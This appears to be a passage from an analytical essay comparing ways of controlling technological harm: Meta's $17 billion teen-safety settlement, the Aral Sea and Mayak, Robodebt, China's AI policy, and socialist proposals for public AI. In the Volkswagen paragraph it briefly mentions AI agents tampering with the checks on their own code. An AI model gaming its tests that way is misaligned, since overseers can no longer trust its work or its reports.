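On 26 August, while Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was still giving evidence, Meta settled with 47 states for about $17 billion. That is about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta has ten years to pay. Daily Journal puts the guaranteed part at $1.2 billion a year, or about two days of Meta's 2025 revenue.

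Unlike a corrective charge, which would fall as the harm fell, this payment stays the same however Meta designs its apps from now on. It may still deter other companies by showing them what a trial might cost. Any pressure on Meta to change its designs has to come from the agreement's other terms or the fear of more lawsuits.

### What the settlement changes

Some terms of Meta's settlement become stricter if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable ones (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026; Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

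| Default for users under 18 | Meta alone | If the rivals follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily time limit** | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram, for five years | 1 hour on each platform, for ten years |
| **Night block** | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| **Meta's payments to the states** | About $1.2 billion a year | Up to $0.5 billion a year more |

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of use, and by default it can't send them notifications overnight or between 8 am and 3 pm on school days. It must stop showing them the number of likes on posts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer them a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

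The time limit is the most important term because it caps hours per user, one of the four quantities that determine an advertising-funded platform's revenue. Meta can still try to fill the permitted two hours, but it earns nothing from a third hour. The alternative feed is a weaker term because teenagers have to choose it. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that during the trial the states accused Mosseri of praising "Take a Break", a feature that nudged young people to close the app, when very few of them used it. Most teenagers will probably skip the alternative feed too and stay on the ranked one.

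Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that the agreement does not change infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, thought it relied too much on parents and too little on changing the feeds that Meta designed to keep children watching. Her complaint is fair for families in which parents lack the time or confidence to refuse a teenager who asks them to remove the limit. But the limit stays in place if parents do nothing, so the burden on them is smaller than with controls they must switch on.

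The clause about rivals deals with a problem that one company can't solve. If Meta alone sends teenagers away after two hours, some will go to TikTok, and TikTok will earn the money instead. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said in a statement quoted by News From The States that changes had to happen across social media to have an effect. That argument suits Meta, but it also fits the survey in which many students would have left TikTok or Instagram if everyone at their college left too. A limit that applied to a whole school's apps at once would make leaving less lonely. The clause is odd, however, because Meta has to pay more if its rivals give in.

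The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the agreement the day she received it. She found it "fair, reasonable, and equitable", according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Texas joined through a parallel judgment. Florida did not join, and its attorney general promised to hold Meta accountable there, Orlando Weekly reports. Individuals and school districts are also continuing their claims. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that he did not expect the agreement to stop the flood of lawsuits over addiction.

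Settling also kept evidence out of public view. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement ended the case before lawyers could cross-examine Mark Zuckerberg (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but Meta doesn't have to follow its recommendations unless the auditor finds a serious weakness. The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never find out whether the time limits improved teenagers' mental health.

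### Does liability punish publishing?

Opponents of these lawsuits think the suits threaten free expression. Two legal protections have shielded American platforms. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power over speech, including a publisher's choice of what to print. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, mostly prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Treating Speech as a Bug, Not a Feature* argues that the March verdicts damaged both. On this view, a feed is a selection of other people's speech, much like a newspaper's front page, so a jury that punishes a company for how it arranges posts is punishing it for editorial choices.

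Reason also objects to the remedies. New Mexico wanted Meta to verify users' ages and restrict encrypted messages. To identify children, a company has to check adults too, and the records could link what people say online to their identities. The settlement raises a similar worry because it requires Meta to be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart within a year.

The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over a product's design, not over what anyone posted. This argument is more convincing for some features than for others. A notification at 2 am wakes a teenager whatever it is about, so a rule against it has little to do with opinions. Ranking is closer to editing, because the company decides which posts people see when it orders them. The settlement also requires stronger controls on content about eating disorders and self-harm, which are rules about speech even if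 nearly everybody approves of them.

In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, the lawyer Jeff Kosseff (2026) argues that the agreement contains restrictions on speech that states could not impose directly. By contrast, Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, said that by asking the court to approve the terms, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. But a company can agree to things that a court could not order, especially when it fears a much larger penalty. The agreement therefore doesn't settle whether a legislature could write the same limits into law. The appeal in Los Angeles may give a higher court its first chance to consider part of that question.

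### Prizes, purchase commitments and antitrust

Liability and taxes discourage projects like A. For projects like B, a government can also promise to pay for results, so that companies bear the risk of failure and officials don't have to guess who will succeed. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison, a clockmaker without scientific credentials, solved the problem with an accurate marine clock, an approach that a grant committee would probably have passed over. He then spent years arguing with officials over whether he had met the conditions. A prize doesn't help much unless somebody can describe success in advance.

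Purchase commitments work similarly, but they reward companies for supplying a product as well as inventing it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses and had to accept a low price afterwards. Michael Kremer, who helped design the scheme, and his co-authors estimated in 2020 that it had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. Such commitments are a good way to reach patients who can't pay. But companies were already far along in developing the first vaccines, so the scheme is better evidence that commitments expand production than that they lead to inventions.

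Antitrust law, which restricts monopolies, changes incentives through competition instead of through the size of a reward. If users could easily leave, a platform would have more reason to treat them well. The American government sued Meta in 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove rivals. Five years later, in November 2025, a judge ruled for Meta because the market had changed and it was now competing with TikTok and YouTube. More competition may also not reduce the harm, since rival platforms can still depend on ads, and AI laboratories in a race have a reason to test less.

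### Acting too early or too late

How well taxes, lawsuits and subsidies work depends on when they are used. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies, workers and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

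CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma, since no tax in 1930 could have reflected damage that nobody suspected. Facebook, which opened in 2004, fits the second half. The states obtained their time limits 22 years later, after a generation had moved much of its social life there. Path dependence is one reason why change gets harder over time. In the engine example, a 40 per cent research subsidy is enough to overcome a 16-fold lead for petrol, but if the government waits until the lead is 81-fold, the subsidy has to exceed 58 per cent.

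The makers of leaded petrol had little reason to study its dangers, which suggests that companies sometimes choose to remain ignorant. A government can respond by making companies pay for independent research early, or by starting with a small charge and raising it as evidence arrives. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can later change or abandon cheaply. Lawsuits are the worst tool for this problem because they nearly always begin after somebody has been hurt, although a large verdict can warn the makers of the next product.

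### Lobbying, gaming and rival countries

The company behind project A gains 5, so it has a strong reason to fight the charge. If the harm of 8 is spread over millions of people, each of them loses too little to hire a lobbyist or even to notice. In 2018 Washington State voters rejected a fee on carbon emissions after opponents, mostly oil companies, spent about $31 million campaigning against it. The voters may simply have disliked more expensive petrol, but the fee's supporters had no comparable industry to pay for their campaign.

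Companies can also satisfy the measure without reducing the harm. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI agent that tampers with the checks on its code does much the same, although at Volkswagen people planned the cheating. Meta's limits will have a milder version of this problem, because teenagers can lie about their age and the company loses money whenever its checks correctly identify a teenager.

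A company that can't avoid a charge may move elsewhere. If Europe taxes the carbon in steel and its neighbours don't, steelmakers can move production there and pollute as much as before. The European Union began charging importers for the carbon in some goods in 2026 to prevent this. Online companies are harder to tax at a border, and their home governments may oppose such taxes. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

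Countries sometimes overcome this rivalry. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside, so producers gained little by moving there. Richer members later paid poorer ones to switch, and every country eventually joined. Chemical companies had substitutes ready to sell, which made the agreement much cheaper. Governments would find it harder to make a similar agreement about technology they want for themselves, such as software that breaks into a rival's computers.

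## Do the harms go away where private profit does not decide?

If technology causes harm mainly because investors seek profit, the harm should be much rarer where the state makes the investments. The Soviet Union is the largest test. From about 1930 until the late 1980s, its government owned nearly all the factories and farmland, and central planners decided what to build. The Christian Science Monitor's *Greening of the USSR* describes how Eastern-bloc leaders persuaded themselves that private profit encouraged companies to overuse nature, and that their own environment could therefore be no worse than the West's.

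### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. It has no outlet, so its size depends mainly on how much water two rivers bring to it. Soviet planners diverted most of that water to irrigate cotton and other crops. The geographer Philip Micklin described the consequences in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988).

| | 1960 | 1987 |
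|---|---|---|
| **Area (square kilometres)** | 68,000 | 41,000 |
| **Volume (cubic kilometres)** | 1,090 | 374 |
| **Average depth (metres)** | 16 | 9 |
| **Salt (grams per litre)** | 10 | 27 |

The Aral Sea's commercial fish catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to nothing by the early 1980s, and about 60,000 jobs were lost. Each year the wind blew an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt off the dry seabed, some of it toxic to crops. Bartrem, Kurbanov and colleagues (2025) report in *Organochlorine Pesticides and Salinity in Karakalpakstan, Uzbekistan* that the lake now holds 9 per cent of its historic volume. They also report that pesticide use in the region reached 72 kilograms a hectare between 1980 and 1992, against 1.6 in the United States. In 2023 they tested 50 water samples for organochlorines, the long-lasting group of pesticides that includes DDT, and all of them exceeded an American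 reference level.

Soviet planners predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that the Aral Sea would shrink, whereas nobody foresaw what CFCs would do to the ozone layer. A number of experts thought losing the sea was worthwhile, because a cubic metre of river water earned far more in a field than in the sea. *Disaster by Design* (2012) mentions a cost-benefit analysis that put the fishery's value far below the cotton's. A few scientists warned of salt storms and a harsher climate, but the planners did not listen.

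In theory, an externality disappears when one owner controls both the activity that causes the harm and the activity that suffers it. The Soviet state owned both the cotton farms and the fishing fleet, and it counted the lost fish. It left out the dust, the bad drinking water and the illness, because these had no price and did not count towards anybody's plan.

People who might have added those costs had no way to be heard. The novelist Raushan Tuliagakov says in Ellis's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* (1990) that people had known about the problem since 1960 but "were not allowed to speak out". Party officials inflated production figures to collect government payments for cotton that did not exist. According to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*, a commission predicted in 1975 that the lake's surface would be 46.3 metres above sea level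 in 1990 if irrigation became more efficient. The improvements were never made, and the actual level was 38 metres.

Planning did reduce one of the harms. When the lake receded from the port of Muynak, the state kept the fish cannery open to preserve 900 jobs, sending it frozen fish by rail from Murmansk, 1,750 miles away. A private owner would almost certainly have closed it.

### What an output target rewards

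A Soviet factory manager's main task was to fulfil the plan, and much of the manager's pay depended on it. Suppose a factory can just reach its target of 1,000 tonnes a month, and the manager earns a bonus of a third of their salary for reaching it. Running a smoke filter would cut output to 980 tonnes. A private owner who ran the filter would lose about 2 per cent of revenue, but the Soviet manager would lose the whole bonus. Neither pays for the damage the smoke does, so both have a reason to leave the filter off, and the Soviet manager's reason may be stronger.

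Targets also shaped Soviet priorities. The CIA's *Environmental Protection in the Soviet Union* reports that until the late 1960s the government almost totally ignored production's effects on the environment, and cites a Soviet author who wrote that supplying water to industry took priority over supplying drinking water.

A private company at least pays for the steel and fuel it wastes. Soviet managers paid low official prices, and the Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that they could also expect the state to cover their losses, which he called a soft budget constraint. But Popov argues in *A Myth of Soft Budget Constraints in Socialist Economies* that such rescues were rare under socialism and became common only during the chaos of the 1990s. Even if he is right, a manager who saved fuel but missed the target still lost the bonus.

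Researchers who compared market and planned economies found more waste in the planned ones. *socialism is bad for environment* (2019), a post on a free-market blog, cites a 1991 study by Mikhail Bernstam, who found that market economies used about a third as much energy and steel per unit of output as socialist ones. It also cites the Polish economist Tomasz Zylicz, who found that the planned economies of Central and Eastern Europe needed two to three times as many inputs as Western Europe. *Capitalism is Saving the Planet Part 2*, from Center of the American Experiment, which also favours markets, quotes an estimate that the Soviet Union emitted about as much air pollution as the United States, though its economy was smaller.

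These groups chose figures that suit them, and Soviet output is hard to value because officials set the prices. The figures also measure pollution per unit of output, not total harm. An economy that pollutes three times as much per unit but produces a third as much as another does the same damage to the air. Soviet citizens got much less income in return for the pollution they breathed.

Evidence from after communism is consistent with the comparison. *Transition to Markets and the Environment* studied 12 formerly planned economies and found that their factories moved towards less polluting goods as prices, ownership and trade changed. There were no reliable emissions statistics, so this is evidence about what factories made, not how much they polluted. The study also attributes the shift partly to stronger environmental rules. Western countries had passed such rules earlier, partly because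 voters, newspapers and courts pressed for them. Comparing the Soviet Union with the United States therefore compares dictatorship with democracy as well as planning with markets.

### Why planned factories resisted new methods

Output targets also discouraged useful inventions. The American economist Joseph Berliner explained why in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976). Suppose a factory makes 100 machines a year and its target is 100. Installing new equipment would stop production for a month, so the factory would make only 92 machines in the first year, but 120 a year after that. The manager would lose the first year's bonus. Planners would then see what the factory could do and raise its target to 120, so the bonus would be no easier to earn. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A private owner could sell 20 more machines every year until competitors caught up.

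The Soviet Union did reward inventors, as Arrow's colleagues had told him, but the manager who had to stop the production line gained little.

When managers did respond to targets, they often met them in ways that defeated their purpose. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that Soviet factories made chandeliers as heavy as they could because planners measured production in tonnes.

Soviet engineers were much more inventive in weapons and space technology than in other fields. The government gave weapons and space the best people and materials, and military inspectors inside the factories could reject bad work. In 1980 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its income on research than the United States did.

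### Weapons without a market

The Soviet Union's first plutonium plant, Mayak, began operating in the Ural mountains in 1948. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) reports that the plant discharged more than 100 petabecquerels of radioactivity into the river Techa between 1949 and 1956, nearly all of it within two years. About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river. The authorities moved 7,500 of them between 1953 and 1960, after they had received most of their radiation. Average doses in the evacuated villages ranged from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts. Natural sources give most people two or three millisieverts a year.

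In 1957 a tank of waste exploded at the same site and released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. Roughly a tenth of it drifted over an area where 270,000 people lived, and the authorities evacuated 10,200. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation* puts the average external dose of the plant's own workers at around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, about ten times the limit that international guidelines now recommend.

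The other well-known accident happened in April 1979 at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, which produced anthrax spores. Workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Officials blamed contaminated meat. They counted 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) report from earlier records that there were human cases up to 4 kilometres downwind and animal cases up to 50. They recovered the bacterium's DNA from two victims and saw no sign of genetic engineering.

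No company stood to profit from either plant. But capitalist countries also did harm with similar programmes. The United States made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, where the chemical company DuPont at first ran the plant for a fee of one dollar. In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area in an experiment to help detect Soviet plants. France, Britain, Canada and Japan all started biological weapons programmes between the world wars, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* recounts, and Japanese experiments with anthrax killed thousands of Chinese people.

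The systems differed more in when they stopped. The United States and Britain ended their biological weapons programmes in the 1960s. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned such weapons from 1975 but, according to Sahl and colleagues, secretly continued its programme for at least 20 years after the others had stopped.

### Did capitalist rivals cause the Soviet harms?

A critic of capitalism can reply that the Soviet Union was never free to plan as it liked. It hurried to build a bomb because the United States had one. *The Disappearing Lake* links the expansion of Soviet irrigation to the Cold War, and cotton exports earned the foreign currency the country needed to buy goods abroad. On this view, Soviet planners cut corners under pressure from rivals, as a company might.

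The reply is convincing about the haste at Mayak but less so about Sverdlovsk. The Soviet programme grew after President Nixon had ended the American one, although Soviet leaders may not have believed that he had. Rivalry doesn't explain why officials reported cotton harvests that didn't exist or left leaking irrigation ditches unlined, both of which made the country poorer. Uzbekistan's government also kept its cotton quotas until 2020, almost 30 years after the Soviet Union broke up.

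The reply also weakens the case against profit. If military rivalry pushes a state to poison its own villages, abolishing private ownership in one country will not prevent that harm. Abolishing it everywhere might not either, since the Soviet Union and China, both communist, fought each other on their border in 1969.

### A welfare department's algorithm

Democracies can also do harm with technology for reasons other than profit. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government reclaimed welfare payments through a scheme that critics named Robodebt. Officials compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, which paid them fortnightly, with the annual income in their tax records.

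Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lawfully claimed benefits for the other half. The software spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, so it treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight when she was claiming. It then sent her a bill, which she had to disprove, sometimes with payslips several years old.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging was probably unlawful, but ministers wanted the savings. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". Some private debt collectors worked on commission, but the government had written the rule and kept the money.

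A department with a savings target had the same reason as a profit-seeking company to ignore errors in its favour. Its victims were poor and scattered, so few could fight back. But they had recourse that the people of Muynak did not. Lawsuits and a change of government ended the scheme and exposed the facts, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Australia may not have learned enough from the case. A reader commenting on Schneier and Sanders's essay cited an August 2026 news report on the software that decides how much home care older Australians receive, and said that staff cannot overrule its decisions.

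### China's mixture of state and market

In China, private companies compete for profit, while the state sets priorities and is often the customer. In 2017 the government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition, one part of this effort. They matched records of political unrest with police purchases and found that local police bought more of the technology after protests. Good weather and other conditions that usually bring people onto the streets later led to fewer protests in places that had bought more of it than in places that had bought less.

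The contracts also changed what the companies invented. In the two years after winning one, a company produced about 50% more software than before, including products for ordinary customers. In a related paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman asked whether money or data was responsible. They compared companies with police contracts from cities that had many surveillance cameras to companies with contracts from cities that had few. Both groups were paid and gained a prestigious client, but the first also got far more video to train on and went on to develop more commercial software.

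The companies wanted profit, but they were paid to improve technology that a government wanted for controlling its citizens. Under Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, companies would respond this way to any customer. A state-owned laboratory with the same orders would probably have built similar software, perhaps more slowly.

The Chinese state also restrains companies when it chooses. In 2021 it limited children to three hours of online gaming a week, a stricter rule than American states obtained from Meta after years of litigation. In 2023 it required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese chatbots avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

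The state also encourages small, cheap AI models. Schneier and Sanders say developers can train them on older chips and people can run some of them on personal computers. This gives people who could not afford American subscriptions access to useful software, along with any dangerous capabilities it has.

### Is the race to build AI a problem of capitalism?

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in a cover story for the winter 2024 issue of the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that the conflict over AI is "capitalism versus humanity." Lovely wrote that companies worth trillions of dollars were trying to make AI more powerful and profitable, while civil society groups were trying to make it reflect other values.

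A critic replied online that the drive to build dangerous technology isn't unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union developed nuclear and biological weapons and handled them no more safely than capitalist countries did, as the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and the Chernobyl reactor explosion showed. China's AI industry, the critic added, follows national goals such as security and growth more than free competition.

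Another reader defended part of Lovely's case, though this reader thought rapid AI progress was mostly a good thing. The reader argued that progress depends on buying enormous numbers of chips, which people in a market economy do readily because they expect to own the returns. A government could spend a fifth of national income on chips, but the officials who decided to do so would gain little personally. The critic accepted that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but thought the effect was too small to make the economic system the best way to understand the danger.

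Lovely answered that all the leading laboratories were corporations, and that governments have to weigh more interests than companies do. Highly capable AI might bring a government growth and military power, but also unrest and unpopularity. If the risk of catastrophe is an externality that society bears, a government is more likely than a company to pay to reduce it. Lovely later expanded on the subject in *Obsolete*, a book about the industry's race to replace workers. Jacobin reviewed the book in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026).

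The evidence on speed supports Lovely's argument. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income in their most expensive year. AI investment in 2026, estimated at $700 billion, equals more than 2 per cent. Governments have never put that share into a single technology in peacetime, and China's government isn't doing so now.

Lovely's argument about who bears the harms works only for some governments. Soviet leaders imposed the harms of producing cotton and plutonium on people who could not vote them out, and Australian ministers imposed the harms of a savings target on people whom few voters noticed. A government is more likely than a company to pay for safety if the people at risk can punish it and it isn't afraid of falling behind another country.

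### Elected boards or many experiments?

Some socialists accept that Soviet planning failed and want neither owners nor officials to control investment. Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, blames the Soviet failure partly on the pursuit of a single goal, since planners maximised output as capitalism maximises profit. In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, he describes a system in which companies still compete in markets but trade in "points" that nobody can turn into personal income or save for future investment. People spend separate "credits" on what they consume.

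Companies that wanted to expand would apply to an Investment Board for their industry. Its members would be elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider public, along with technical experts. They would judge each proposal on its social benefits as well as its cost. A public database, the Data Matrix, would forecast the effects of each option, and citizens could petition to change what it measures.

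Evgeny Morozov, who had criticised Zuboff for blaming only one business model, objected in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* that nobody can judge a technology like AI in advance, because people find out what it is for by using it, and using it changes what they want. A board that required chatbots to be fair, private and good for people would still be applying values its members had settled before anyone had lived with the chatbots. He would rather see cities, cooperatives and social movements run many well-funded AI projects of their own and abandon the ones that disappoint.

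Benanav replied that experiments compete for money. Schools could try existing AI tools from their ordinary budgets without asking anyone. But if one district wanted its own AI application costing 20 to 30 million points, and the whole education sector had 100 million to invest that year, other projects would have to wait. Somebody has to choose, and he pointed out that Morozov never says who would. Benanav would rather have elected people choose in public than leave it to profit or lobbying.

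In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov answered that Benanav had misread him. He wrote that he does not oppose collective decisions, but that people will feel alienated from values that come from distant committees. He also complained that Benanav had not explained how to get from the present economy to the proposed one. Benanav offered an explanation in *Beyond capitalism* (May 2026), where he argues for a series of reforms, each of which would shift enough power to make the next possible.

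Benanav is right that somebody must ration money, and most of Morozov's examples need a lot of it. But Benanav's own essay contains evidence for Morozov. It describes AI agents as repeatedly announced and never delivered, and treats the technology as a weak candidate for investment, yet agents now complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. A board that had followed his advice would have judged the technology prematurely, though it might also have slowed the race that worries Lovely.

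The Aral Sea is a harder test for both proposals. Under Benanav's system, the Data Matrix would have made the forecasts public and fishing towns could have argued their case, which would have been a great improvement. But nearly 40 million people lived in the region, most of them dependent on irrigated farming, while the fishery supported 60,000 jobs, so an elected board might well have voted for the cotton. Morozov's experiments would not have saved the lake either, because two groups cannot use the same river water in different ways and compare results.

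### Switzerland's public AI model

Apertus is a small-scale working example of public investment in AI. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, with about 40 per cent of the text not in English. Commercial developers have little reason to spend money on languages with few customers.

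The Swiss team also published the code, the training methods and a full account of the data, so outsiders can check where a fault comes from. Most companies that give models away keep these to themselves. The developers collected openly available text, removed text with restrictive licences, and left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies to stay away, even when the request came after the text had been collected. That is more considerate than the usual practice, but owners who didn't object had not necessarily given permission. It is therefore not the same as using only data licensed for AI, which is what Schneier and Sanders say the developers did.

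When it came out, the larger version did about as well on tests of general knowledge as a model of similar size that Meta had released the year before. It was well behind the best commercial models, especially at mathematics and programming. The Swiss group shared one national supercomputer with climate scientists and other researchers, and could not afford to match the leading models.

Apertus can't show that a public laboratory would build the most capable AI with less harm, because the group has not tried to build it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rewiring Democracy Now* summarises Schneier and Sanders's more modest case, that public AI should counterbalance corporate AI. A hospital or school that can use a free, well-documented model has more bargaining power with commercial suppliers. But a public service with hundreds of millions of users would need a large annual budget from governments,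 which could cut it.
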